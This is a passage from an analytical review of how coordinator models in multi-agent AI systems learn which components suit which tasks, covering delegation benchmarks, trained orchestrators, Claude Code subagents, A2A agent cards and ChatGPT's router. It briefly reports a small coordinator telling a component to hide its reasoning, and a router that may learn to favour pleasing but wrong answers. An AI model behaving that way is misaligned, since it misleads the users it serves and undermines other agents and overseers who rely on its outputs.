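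A more basic problem is that much of the gain may have little to do with matching tasks to specialists. MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all have an estimated ceiling of 0.80 on GAIA, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.93 there as a coordinator. A rule that sent every GAIA task to Gemini 3.1 Pro might therefore beat the estimated ceiling while storing only one model's name. At least on GAIA, the ceiling probably reflects how unequal the models are more than the value of detailed profiles.

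### Coordinators that must delegate

*SwarmBench*, by a different group (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), does not let the coordinator work alone. The coordinator may not use tools or answer the question itself, and part of the task material is hidden from it. It has to split the task, create subagents, pick a model for each one and combine their results. It chooses from six fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and always receives a description of each, written from public information.

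The benchmark has eight kinds of task with 50 samples each. In one, the system must download the right files from among many decoys. In another, it must use logs and other records to find the cause of a software failure. A third is a treasure hunt in which the coordinator stays at a base and sends scouts and carriers across a hidden map.

GPT-5.4 was the best coordinator, with an average score of 50.5. The six pool models averaged between 17.9 and 24.4 when they worked alone.

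A coordinator's own ability still affects the result when it is forced to delegate. On the mathematics task, teams coordinated by GPT-5.4 scored 83.0, while the best model in the pool scored 31.6 alone. Some of that difference may come from having several subagents work on one problem, but the coordinator may also do a lot of the mathematics when it writes their instructions.

The same group then developed SwarmExp, a method that gives the coordinator notes from past runs. A language model reads the transcripts and writes three kinds of notes. Workflow templates describe how to organize a class of tasks, and tips give shorter advice, such as how to avoid redundant work. Model cards record how each pool model performed, including how often it produced malformed output and which subtasks suited it.

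With all three kinds of notes, GPT-5.4's scores on four tasks rose by an average of 4.0 points. The researchers then removed one kind at a time, which lowered the scores by these amounts:

| Task | Without templates | Without tips | Without model cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about many documents | 1.42 | 2.86 | 0.74 |
| Causes of software failures | 1.86 | 2.42 | 3.87 |
| Long survey articles | 0.67 | 0.65 | 3.05 |
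| Tables compiled from web searches | 0.93 | 1.09 | 2.33 |
| Average | 1.22 | 1.75 | 2.49 |

Information about the components therefore appeared to matter more than advice on organizing the work, but the effects are small. With 50 samples per task, the 2.49 points for model cards equal about five fully solved samples out of 200, and the difference between model cards and tips equals one or two.

The SwarmBench group reports no repeated runs for this comparison, but it ran two other coordinators five times on each of five tasks, and their scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.6 points. If GPT-5.4's scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the difference between two four-task averages has a standard deviation of roughly 0.85. The loss from removing model cards is about three times that, so it is probably real. The difference between model cards and tips is smaller than one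 standard deviation, so the ranking could easily change in another run.

On the questions about many documents, the coordinator scored higher with no notes (48.8) than with any two of the three kinds (46.2 to 48.3). Perhaps the notes work on this task only when all three kinds are present, but random variation seems more likely.

Another weakness is that the notes came from runs on SwarmBench itself, and Gao and colleagues mention no separate test questions. They told the summarizing model to strip concrete details from the templates and tips, but a model card could still reflect how a model did on the same questions used in the test. The notes were also fairly specific to each task. As coordinator, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.1 on the web-search task without notes, 23.6 with notes from that task, and 11.4 with notes from the task about many documents.

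The notes carried over better from one coordinator to another. GPT-5.4's notes improved results in 14 of the 16 pairings of four other coordinators with four tasks. This makes sense if much of the notes' content describes the components and tasks rather than GPT-5.4.

In SwarmExp, the coordinator's instructions always included the public descriptions of its components, so the 2.49 points are what the model cards added to those descriptions. SwarmExp did not test a coordinator with no information about the six models, which might have done a good deal worse.

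### A separate record for each kind of task

A component can be good at a skill in one setting and bad at it in another. The shoe retailer's translation model, for example, does well on print and badly on handwriting. In the system Qiao (2026) built for *CADMAS-CTX*, each agent keeps a separate record of its peers for every combination of skill and context. A context might be "hard tasks whose steps depend on one another".

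Each record is a Beta distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible success rate between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape. They start from a weak guess based on the peer's own claims, and then α grows by 1 with every success and β by 1 with every failure. The agent calculates a score from them:

mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / ((α + β)² (α + β + 1))

score = mean − 0.5 × √variance

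The mean is the estimated success rate. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is large when the agent has seen few results, which lowers the score. The agent delegates only if the best peer's score exceeds its own by more than 0.05.

Suppose a coordinator needs a peer to translate handwriting, and every record starts at α = 1 and β = 1. Peer P has succeeded on all 3 of its handwriting tasks, so its record is α = 4 and β = 1. Its mean is 0.80 and its standard deviation is 0.163, which gives a score of 0.72. Peer Q has succeeded on 31 of 40, so its record is α = 32 and β = 10. Q has a lower mean, 0.76, but its standard deviation is only 0.065, so it scores 0.73 and ranks just ahead of P.

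If the coordinator has succeeded on 28 of 40 such tasks, its own score is 0.66. Q's score is more than 0.05 higher, so Q does the translation. If the coordinator has succeeded on 30 of 40, its score is 0.70, and it does the translation itself.

This is the opposite of UCB1, the bandit method that favors components it has rarely tried. Qiao's rule is safer when a failure does lasting harm, but a good peer that happens to fail its first few tasks may never get another, and the coordinator would then never learn that the peer is good. Based on the standard bandit bounds, Qiao states that regret grows only logarithmically under this rule. But those bounds depend on the method continuing to try uncertain options, and a rule that subtracts for uncertainty doesn't ensure that.

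Qiao first used 200 programming problems to check whether the better model depends on the context. GPT-4o solved 91.2 percent of the easier problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89.5 percent. On the harder ones, Claude solved 56.5 percent and GPT-4o 38.0 percent. This confirms that the better model can depend on the context, but choosing by difficulty helps little here. Always using Claude solves 75.0 percent of the whole set, while using GPT-4o for the easier problems and Claude for the harder ones solves 75.9 percent.

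The gains were larger on full benchmarks. On GAIA, Qiao used a team of three agents, all running GPT-4o: a web searcher, a programmer and a generalist. The contexts were GAIA's three difficulty levels. Accuracy over five runs was 0.442 with separate records for each level, 0.381 with static profiles that had one record per skill, and 0.354 with the default routing of AutoGen, a widely used framework for running several agents together. AutoGen made 18.4 model calls per task, compared with 5.1 for Qiao's system.

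Most of these figures are plausible, but they are inconsistent as stated. Qiao reports 54 tasks at level 1, 25 at level 2 and 86 at level 3, with accuracies of 0.485 at level 1 and 0.180 at level 3. An overall accuracy of 0.442 would then require solving about 31 level 2 tasks, when there are only 25. The arithmetic works if the counts for levels 2 and 3 were swapped. In that case, the improvement on level 3, from 0.051 to 0.180, is about three tasks out of 25.

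Qiao also used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Two agents ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one set up for quick local edits and the other for work across a whole code base. They solved 22.3 percent of the problems with static profiles and 31.4 percent with the full method. With separate records but no uncertainty penalty, they solved 26.5 percent, so the separation and the penalty each contributed about half of the gain.

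Almost all of the improvement came from problems with linked steps, where success rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent. Static profiles had led the coordinator to send these problems to the quick editor because the editor had done well on simple ones. The totals are again slightly off, since Qiao's rates for the two kinds of problem imply 23.0 and 30.2 percent overall, a gain of about 7 points instead of 9.

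More detail didn't always help. When Qiao divided the GAIA tasks into 12 contexts instead of three, accuracy fell from 0.442 to 0.395 because each record had fewer results. Mislabelled contexts also lowered performance. On SWE-bench Lite, the method solved 29.5 percent of problems when 70 percent of the labels were right, but it did slightly worse than static profiles when only 50 percent were right.

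Both models date from 2024 and were already old when the study appeared. That limits how far the results apply, because choosing well matters most when components often fail. GPT-4o agents with the best records solved 44 percent of GAIA, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 93 percent in DecisionBench. If each available model succeeds nine times in ten, choosing perfectly between them can add at most ten percentage points.

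### Forced and optional delegation

DecisionBench seems to contradict the other two studies, but its coordinators delegated so rarely that choosing better peers could have little effect. They averaged at most 0.41 delegations per task, and almost none on τ-bench. If a fifth of tasks involved a delegation, profiles redirected 15 percent of those to a better peer, and the better peer raised the chance of success by 20 percentage points, the overall gain would be 0.6 points (0.2 × 0.15 × 20). DecisionBench measured average effects with a standard error of 0.8 points, so it could easily have missed a gain that small. If every task involved one delegation, the same profiles would add 3 points.

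In SwarmBench, every result had to pass through a component the coordinator had chosen, so a bad choice had more chances to do damage. Qiao's agents could do the work themselves, but the records also determined which agent first received each task. Even a coordinator that kept the whole task had been selected because of its record.

That would reconcile the three studies, but another experiment suggests that the amount of delegation can't be the whole explanation. In *MS-Eval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 166 office tasks and judged that 89 called for delegation. Delegation was optional. In one condition, the coordinator received an ideal plan stating when to delegate and what kind of subagent to use. Its agreement with the plan, on a scale that penalizes both missing and unnecessary delegations, rose from 27.1 to 92.5 percent. Even so, on the 88 tasks where it delegated, it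 succeeded about as often as a single agent. On the tasks it solved, it took about 13 percent fewer steps but cost more than three times as much.

The subagents in that test differed in their instructions and tools. Ding and colleagues designed the plans to let subagents work in parallel and to keep long documents out of the coordinator's working memory. Such a plan can save time, but it can't supply an ability that the coordinator lacks. Information about components should improve results most when much of the work goes through the components and they differ in what they can do. SwarmBench came closer to meeting both conditions than MS-Eval did.

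A coordinator's freedom not to delegate affects the size of the measured benefit, and what the coordinator is told can change how often it delegates. When Ding and colleagues replaced general subagents with specialists, the coordinator failed to delegate on 16.8 percent of the tasks that called for it, down from 52.8 percent. But it also delegated on 57.1 percent of the tasks that didn't need it, up from 9.0 percent. In DecisionBench, by contrast, information made coordinators delegate less.

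The studies differ in other ways that could matter. SwarmExp's coordinator was much stronger than the models in its pool, while each DecisionBench coordinator's peers were often as good as it was. DecisionBench built its profiles from separate tasks, but SwarmExp apparently didn't. Qiao compared detailed records with coarser ones, so that study provides little evidence about coordinators with no records.

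### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would use the same coordinators, components and tasks throughout, and vary two things independently. Half of the coordinators could do the work themselves, while the other half would have to delegate all of it. Within each half, some would receive no profiles, some accurate profiles, and some shuffled profiles that describe the wrong components. All coordinators would get the same advice about when to delegate. The components would have labels such as "Model 7", so that coordinators couldn't rely on prior knowledge of Claude or Gemini.

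If accurate profiles improved results only when delegation was required, the lack of delegation would explain DecisionBench's flat scores. If they helped equally whether or not delegation was required, DecisionBench's familiar names or one-sided advice would be more likely causes. If they helped in neither case, the profiles would be uninformative or the components too similar. The shuffled profiles would show whether any benefit comes from accurate content or just from longer instructions that make a coordinator more careful. Using components with equal average scores but different strengths would also help, since a coordinator couldn't then succeed by always picking the strongest.

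Such an experiment would need roughly 6,300 runs per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 2.5 percentage points when about half of the tasks succeed. Using the same tasks in every condition would reduce that number. DecisionBench had 4,675 runs per condition, and the SwarmExp ablation had 200.

Every component in these studies was a general language model, some with a specialist role written into their instructions, rather than a narrow, self-ignorant module. A general model can attempt almost any request and can sometimes reply that a request is unclear or that it lacks a tool. A plotting program given the question about falling sales can't attempt an answer or report the problem. With narrow components, a bad assignment would therefore do more harm and the coordinator would get less warning of it, so information about the components would be more valuable.

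On the other hand, a coordinator might need less information when its components are narrow. It can learn nearly everything about what a calculator can do from a one-line description, but a similar description of GPT-5-mini leaves out most of the model's strengths and weaknesses. A bare list of narrow components might therefore provide most of the benefit that requires a detailed record with general models. The same experiment could test this with a pool of translation models, calculators and plotting programs, by comparing a coordinator given only the list with one also given each component's success rates.

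## What coordinators learn when they are trained

The coordinators in those experiments received descriptions that somebody else had written, but training can replace those descriptions. The coordinator assigns work, a program scores the results, and training adjusts the coordinator's weights (the numbers inside its neural network) to make successful assignments more likely. If the coordinator then assigns work well, its weights must hold some usable information about the components, even though nobody wrote it down.

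Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) used this method at Sakana AI, a Japanese company, in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*. Their coordinator, the Conductor, is a language model with 7 billion parameters (weights). It coordinates seven components: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, one of which appears twice, with different settings. The Conductor sees them only as "Model 0", "Model 1" and so on, so it can't use anything it has read about GPT-5.

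For each training question, the Conductor writes 64 plans of up to five steps. Each step names a component, gives it an instruction and states which earlier answers it may see. In one plan for a programming problem, Model 2 designs an algorithm and Model 0 then writes it in Python. A program runs every plan and scores it 1 if the final answer is right, 0.5 if it is wrong and 0 if the plan is unreadable. How strongly a plan affects the weights depends on its advantage:

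advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose 16 of the 64 plans produce the right answer and the other 48 a wrong one. The average score is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so each successful plan has an advantage of +1.73 and each failed plan −0.58. The update makes choices like those in the successful plans more likely. If all 64 plans get the same score, the Conductor learns nothing from the question. The components' weights never change.

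The Conductor wrote about 51,000 plans in 200 rounds of training. On competition programming, it settled on having Gemini and Claude plan and GPT-5 write the final code. Early in training it had also tried GPT-5 as a planner, with much worse results. Nobody told it that this arrangement worked worse. However, its instructions included four sample plans from earlier training runs, and Nielsen and colleagues think these carried some information about which models combine well.

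### How much the trained coordinators gain

*TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), another Sakana AI project, gave the same seven components a far smaller coordinator, with 0.6 billion parameters. At each turn, the coordinator chooses a component and gives it one of three roles. A thinker plans, a worker carries out a step and a verifier checks the answer. Training adjusts fewer than 20,000 of the coordinator's parameters with an evolutionary method. Each round tries about 32 random variations, scores each on 16 runs and starts the next round from a weighted average of the best.

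Other teams reward more than correct answers. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to direct search tools, a code interpreter and language models up to GPT-5. A failed attempt scores zero, and a successful one scores more if it is cheap, fast and in line with the user's stated preferences. *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) first trained a 7-billion-parameter router to imitate 61,201 successful examples from stronger models, then had it practise on 2,976 questions that those models had failed. In practice, a correct answer scores between 0.9 and 1 depending on cost, and a wrong one at most 0.1. The router directs nine commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

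In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter coordinator by imitation alone, using about 2,000 examples of Gemini 3 Flash coordinating, without scoring the model's own attempts. The coordinator creates subagents by choosing an instruction, background information, tools and a model for each, but can't act on a task itself.

The tests differ, so the scores below are comparable only within a row.

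| System | Coordinator's parameters | Test | Best single component | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductor | 7 billion | Seven benchmarks | 74.8 (GPT-5) | 77.3 |
| TRINITY | 0.6 billion | Three benchmarks not used in training | 52.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 54.2 |
| ToolOrchestra | 8 billion | Humanity's Last Exam | 35.1 (GPT-5) | 37.1 |
| Uno-Orchestra | 7 billion | Seven groups of benchmarks | 74.3 (Claude Opus) | 75.5 |
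| AOrchestra | 8 billion | GAIA | 49.1 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 68.5 |

Four of the five systems beat their best component by only one to three points. Cui and colleagues' headline score is higher, at 77.0, but it was averaged across the benchmarks differently from Claude Opus's score. AOrchestra's gain looks much larger because Gemini 3 Flash ran alone in a very simple program. Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.1 in OpenHands, a fuller framework.

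Some of the improvement comes from doing more work on each question. When Nielsen and colleagues capped the length of every component's answers, the Conductor averaged 72.4 on four benchmarks and Gemini averaged 64.1. With a cap five times as high, Gemini averaged 67.6, which closes more than a third of the gap.

Performance also depends on telling the components apart. In one test, Nielsen and colleagues sent every step of the Conductor's plans to GPT-5. On three benchmarks, GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6, the plans with only GPT-5 averaged 69.8, and the normal Conductor averaged 72.9. So about 70 percent of the Conductor's gain over GPT-5 alone came from using different components. TRINITY scored 70.4 normally and 66.0 when it always called GPT-5 and could choose only roles.

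AOrchestra's trained coordinator could give work only to Gemini 3 Flash, so training can't have taught it which model to choose. It learned to divide tasks and write better instructions, and it made 56 percent more attempts than before training. AOrchestra's result therefore provides little evidence about capability models.

Uno-Orchestra's main benefit may be lower cost. Cui and colleagues report $5.58 per query for Claude Opus and about $0.10 for their system. The exact ratio is doubtful because they also report 1,847 tokens, which at $5.58 would be about $3,000 per million tokens, far above the list price of any of these models.

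### How small the capability model can be

TRINITY's design lets us estimate how much information about the components a coordinator needs. Its small language model reads the conversation and turns it into a list of 1,024 numbers. A final layer holds 1,024 weights for each component. To score a component, the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Components with higher scores are more likely to get the work. The arithmetic is similar to that of Drexler's index and a mixture-of-experts gate, except that TRINITY's components were finished products.

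The seven components therefore take up 7,168 weights, and the three roles another 3,072. Xu and colleagues also trained a version in which only this final layer could change, so everything it learned about GPT-5, Gemini and the other models had to fit into those 10,240 weights, about 20 kilobytes at two bytes each. This version averaged 67.9 on the four training benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for the full version.

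A much shorter capability model would have achieved much of TRINITY's gain. Under the same limits, GPT-5 was the best single component on competition programming, and Gemini was the best on the other three benchmarks. A rule that sent programming to GPT-5 and everything else to Gemini would average 68.5. Gemini alone averages 64.1, so the rule provides about two thirds of the gain. It was chosen with hindsight, but it is the same kind of map as "X to A, Y to B".

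Compression has limits, though. Xu and colleagues also tried a final layer with only about 100 weights for each component or role. It averaged 63.5, less than a coordinator that always called GPT-5 and chose only the roles. The small weight totals also exclude the rest of the language model, which has to recognize the kind of question. TRINITY still has to solve Rice's problem of finding good features, and it does so with 0.6 billion parameters that came mostly from earlier training.

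The Conductor's size seems to matter more for writing instructions than for choosing components. Nielsen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version that came to use the components in the same proportions as the 7-billion version. The larger one still did better, which they attribute to clearer instructions. In one case, the smaller Conductor instructed a component to hide its reasoning, so the next component couldn't build on it. When they retrained the 7-billion version to give every component the same instruction, "Solve the user question", its programming score fell from 64.3 to 58.6, while its scores on the other three benchmarks each fell by less than a point.

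These results support Drexler's view that managing specialists takes little of the knowledge needed to do their work. TRINITY's coordinator could not solve most of these problems itself, and it doesn't have to plan, because it can assign planning to a thinker. This is some evidence against Ngo's claim that an overseer needs a broad understanding of the world, but the results cover only questions with checkable answers and at most five turns, not work like managing a drug trial for three years.

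AOrchestra's tasks are longer, and a stronger coordinator helped a great deal on them. With the same subagents, the 8-billion-parameter coordinator scored 57.0 on GAIA before training and 68.5 after, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.0 as coordinator without any training. Cui and colleagues also found that a 4-billion-parameter router nearly matched their 7-billion-parameter one after imitation but fell behind after practice, most on tasks that required many steps with tools. So a compact capability model may be enough for choosing components, while planning long tasks and interpreting the results still require a more capable model.

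Yet a highly capable model is not necessarily a good coordinator. Nielsen and colleagues replaced the Conductor with GPT-5. Across four benchmarks, GPT-5 averaged 72.2 alone, 70.0 when it coordinated the best three components, and 60.0 when it coordinated all seven. The trained Conductor averaged 75.6. In Xu and colleagues' test, Gemini scored 53.8 as coordinator, about ten points below its score alone.

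Nielsen and colleagues blame the large models' mistaken preconceptions about which components are good at what. But they gave these models the same prompts as the Conductor. If those prompts identified the components only by number, GPT-5 could not tell which ones were weak, and the comparison mainly shows the value of experience with this pool. Preconceptions do cause problems elsewhere. Su and colleagues found that an untrained GPT-5 coordinator mostly called GPT-5-mini, while an untrained 8-billion-parameter model relied heavily on GPT-5 regardless of cost.

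### What happens when the components change

A coordinator that has only memorized which component suits which task will fail when the pool of components changes. Judging unfamiliar components from descriptions or a few trials is a more general skill.

TRINITY's training is close to pure memorization. Its final layer has one set of weights for each component, so an eighth component would have no score until someone added and trained a new set. If a provider replaced the model behind an existing component, the weights would still reflect the old model's strengths.

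The Conductor can still work when some of its models are unavailable. Nielsen and colleagues briefly trained it further, allowing only a random subset of the seven models for each question. With only the three commercial models, it then matched its earlier performance. With only the open models, which it had rarely used before, it beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10 percent. However, all of these models were in the original pool, so the Conductor could have learned a fixed fact about each model's number and skipped the absent ones. The test doesn't show that it could assess a new model.

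Cui and colleagues tried to rule out memorization by reshuffling the workers' labels for every training attempt. "Worker 3" may be Claude Opus on one attempt and a cheap Gemini model on the next, so memorizing which label goes with which abilities wouldn't help the router. It has up to eight turns to infer from the results which workers are good. But its standard instructions also list each worker's price and permitted skills. If these stayed visible during training, the price could identify a worker and suggest how able it was.

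When Cui and colleagues showed an earlier version of the router the workers' real names, accuracy rose by less than a point in each subject area, but the cost per query rose from 16 to 82 cents. The router apparently used the names to favor expensive models that it hardly needed. The small gain in accuracy could mean that the router had already inferred most of what it could learn from the names. It could also mean that most of the nine workers were good enough for most tasks, so the router needed little information about any of them.

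They also tested a weaker pool of mostly Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and their system still outperformed a competing router. If they retrained their router for that pool, the result shows that the training method transfers, but not whether a trained router would work with a pool it wasn't trained on.

ToolOrchestra relies on descriptions of its tools. To describe a language model, Su and colleagues run it on ten sample tasks and have another model summarize what it did and whether it succeeded. These descriptions are much like the model cards that helped in SwarmBench. Each training example then offers a random selection of tools at varying prices, which discourages the coordinator from depending on a fixed set. Su and colleagues report that the trained coordinator also works well with tools it never saw in training. This is the best evidence from these systems that a coordinator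 can learn something more general than a memorized table. But for a new tool, the capability model is mostly in the description, and the coordinator has learned how to use that description.

ToolOrchestra averaged 45.7 in Cui and colleagues' comparison of 22 existing systems, far below Claude Opus alone. An unfamiliar pool might explain this, but ToolOrchestra solved only 8.9 percent of the problems from a mathematics contest, a score so low that a mismatch between the system and the testing software seems at least as likely.

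A general model can also coordinate unfamiliar components with no special training. Ruan and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to direct subagents that ran on one of three models. On GAIA, each model did better as a subagent than alone:

| Model | Alone | As subagents under Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.1 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.7 | 67.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9 | 60.6 |

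The same coordinator also worked with two different programs for running its subagents. But in each of these tests it had only one kind of subagent, so it didn't have to compare them. When it could choose among several models, its score was 72.1, lower than when it used only Gemini 3 Flash. Ruan and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read records of past runs and revise the coordinator's instructions over five rounds. The score rose to 75.2 and the cost fell from 70 to 57 cents per task. This kind of learning doesn't change the weights, and it stores the lessons as text that people can read and edit.

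### What the weights represent

Good routing doesn't show how a coordinator stores information about its components. Its weights might contain something like a success rate for each component, or only a tendency to call GPT-5 when a question looks like programming.

Xu and colleagues studied TRINITY with probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal activity. From the list of 1,024 numbers, one probe identified which of the four benchmarks a question came from every time, compared with a quarter of the time for guessing. Another predicted which component the coordinator would choose with 71 percent accuracy. This second result is weak evidence that TRINITY represents the components, because the coordinator calculates its choice from the same list, so a probe was bound to have some success. The probes clearly show that TRINITY represents the type of task, but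 they did not test whether it represents how often GPT-5 succeeds.

Training doesn't always produce useful information of either kind. When Xu and colleagues trained the same design with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, it kept choosing components almost evenly and scored 25.3 on programming instead of 61.5. A random search often settled on a single component or role. Both methods had about as many trial runs as the evolutionary one.

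There is less evidence about what these coordinators represent about themselves. Uno-Orchestra comes closest to needing such information, since its router can answer a question directly instead of delegating. The router is instructed to do this when a one-step task is within its own capability, and 15.6 percent of the examples it imitated were direct answers. But stronger models wrote those examples with access to the correct answers, so imitation taught the router when those models had chosen to answer directly, not what it could do itself. Only the later practice scored the router's own answers, and what it learned about its ability from that practice could be as simple as a habit of answering short factual questions.

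Nielsen and colleagues let one version of the Conductor call itself. It receives its earlier plan and the resulting answer, then either returns the answer or writes a new plan. On BigCodeBench, a programming test it had not trained on, its score rose from 37.8 to 40.0, which is about three problems out of 148. In the second round it used GPT-5 less and Claude and Gemini more. Nielsen and colleagues interpret this as the Conductor recognizing that GPT-5 was doing badly. But the same shift would occur if the Conductor followed a simpler rule of trying a different component whenever an answer looks wrong, which requires no estimate of GPT-5's ability or the Conductor's own.

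In some plans, the Conductor asks Gemini 2.5 Pro to do the Conductor's own job of dividing the task and directing the other models. Training would strengthen this habit whenever plans that began this way scored above average, so the Conductor's weights may not encode any comparison of Gemini's planning ability with its own.

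## What orchestrated systems in use show

Sakana AI's coordinators learned about their components by trial and error. Widely used products commonly use a simpler method, in which someone writes a sentence or two about each component and a general language model reads these descriptions before assigning work.

### Short descriptions in a coding agent

In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the user talks to a main agent, which can hand side tasks to subagents. A custom subagent is usually a text file with a name, a description of when to use it and longer instructions. When a request matches a subagent's description, the main agent writes a task for that subagent, which works in its own conversation and returns only its results.

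Whoever creates the subagent supplies its description, which may be the user, a plugin author, or Claude itself if the user asks for a new subagent. The description contains instructions as well as information. Anthropic suggests adding a phrase such as "use proactively" to encourage delegation, which makes the main agent call the subagent more often but doesn't improve the subagent's work.

The descriptions have to be short because they take up room in the main agent's working memory. Claude Code displays a warning when they total more than 15,000 tokens, or roughly 11,000 words. Details belong in the subagent's own instructions, which load only when it runs, so the main agent usually chooses a subagent without having seen how it will do the work. It could read the file first, but it doesn't need to in order to delegate. The main agent always sees the descriptions, whereas DecisionBench's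 coordinators chose better when they had to request the information.

A description changes when somebody edits the file. Claude Code has a command that runs test prompts with and without a plugin and scores the results, so plugin authors can base their edits on evidence. A subagent can also keep a memory between conversations, but only for its own use. The memory holds lessons about the code, such as recurring bugs, not a record of the subagent's successes for the main agent to consult.

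By default, a custom subagent runs on the same model as the agent that starts it. Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) puts the limit at a thousand subagents in a single run. They differ in their instructions and tools, and most start with a fresh conversation. Much of the benefit comes from keeping search results and logs out of the main conversation, which has little to do with differences in ability. If the main agent predicts how well such a subagent will do, it is largely predicting how well its own model would do with those instructions and tools. This is an odd case for the claim that self-modeling moves into the coordinator, because the subagent and the coordinator are nearly the same thing.

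A coordinator that can do the work itself may also delegate very little. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "pseudo-orchestration" in *SemaClaw* for systems whose supposed coordinator does most of the reasoning itself. They say developers often run into this, though their source is an online forum. Their remedy is to have a language model list the subtasks and their dependencies, and then have an ordinary program run them.

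### Agent cards

Claude Code's subagents normally belong to one user or organization, whereas the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is for agents that belong to different companies. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version appeared in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), A2A already runs in finance, supply chains and mobile phones. Huawei's phone assistant, for example, uses it to hand long tasks to agents inside apps.

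Each agent has a card, a small file that other agents can read. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* lists the usual contents: a name and description, an address, login requirements, supported protocol features, and skills, each with a description and examples. A coordinator can fetch the card from a standard web address, search a registry of cards, or have the details built in. None of the listed fields is a success rate. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, a shortened version, requires a description of the agent's "domain of action/solution space", which again covers the agent's purpose rather than how often it succeeds.

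An agent doesn't have to write or even read its card, though the A2A Project calls the card a self-description. A programmer could publish a card listing addition and division for a calculator that contains no information about itself. Cards therefore suit such components better than Smith's contract net does, because a node in that system has to check its own abilities before it bids.

A2A also deliberately hides the components' workings from the coordinator. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a principle of "opaque execution", under which agents cooperate based on declared capabilities and don't need to share their plans or how their tools work. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* adds that agents can delegate without sharing internal memory. Companies have reason to want this, since they may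 be competitors.

A coordinator has to rely on the card without proof that the listed skills work. A signature proves who published the card, but it doesn't prevent the kind of inflated claims that misled the router in Prakash's simulations.

Many published cards have more basic faults. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, checked 22,341 web hosts from a catalogue of companies offering programming interfaces. About 20,000 responded, and 65 providers had a card. Only 10 of the 65 cards passed every structural check, while 41 broke a mandatory rule of the format. Fifteen were at an old address that up-to-date programs don't check. The survey misses private systems such as Huawei's, so it is weak evidence of total use.

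Lane blames the lack of feedback to companies about whether their published cards work. This seems right, and a company that doesn't learn that its card is unreadable is also unlikely to learn that one of its listed skills fails half the time.

### A router inside ChatGPT

The router that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 is the best example in a mass-market product of a capability model that learns from results. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. The router chooses based on the conversation's type and complexity, the need for tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this".

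OpenAI trained the router continuously on records of when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were measurably correct, so nobody had to write a description of either model for it to read. A user who switches from the fast model to the slower one provides evidence that the router's first choice was wrong. But these signals can conflict. If people prefer a confident wrong answer, the router learns what pleases them as well as what is true. Cifuentes raised this problem about agents whose goals refer only to what they observe.

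The router needs only Rice's map from the features of a request to the better choice, not information about how either model works. It doesn't answer questions itself, so it doesn't need an estimate of its own ability to answer them.

Some of these choices also depend on users' settings and subscriptions. In March 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT n’utilise pas une seule IA* reported that ChatGPT often chose the model according to the complexity of the request, and that users could turn automatic switching off. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Gets GPT-6 And Intelligent UI For Interactive Answers* reports that by October, paying users got GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chat and free users got GPT-6 Luna. The highest thinking level used GPT-6 Astra. Assigning models by subscription is very crude, but it requires no prediction about the question.

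OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it planned to combine the abilities of its fast and reasoning models in a single model, a small instance of the merging that Ngo predicted. A separate router has to estimate whether the fast model will get a question wrong, while a merged model that sets its own thinking time has to estimate whether its own quick answer will be wrong. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 decides better than its predecessor when to look something up, which depends partly on what the model can answer from memory. A habit of searching for recent events would account for some of this improvement. Even so, merging components seems to create a more direct need for a system to have information about itself than coordinating separate ones does.

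### A physics project with several grades of model

In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) used a team of AI agents to prove a theorem from quantum physics in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Physicists can describe a chain of quantum particles with a set of matrices, and different sets may describe the same states. The theorem establishes that two sets in a standard form describe the same states exactly when a single invertible matrix X converts one into the other (B = XAX⁻¹ for each pair of matrices). The core of the proof takes about 62,000 lines.

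The coordinator, which the researchers call the orchestrator, sent work to a proof writer, a scout that searched Lean's mathematical library, a simplifier that tidied proofs, and an agent that kept a readable outline (the "blueprint") consistent with the code. An automated reviewer compared the results with the published literature. The orchestrator's instructions, a fixed text in the system's configuration, specify which agent suits which job. For example, new proofs go to the proof writer, and questions about existing lemmas go to the scout.

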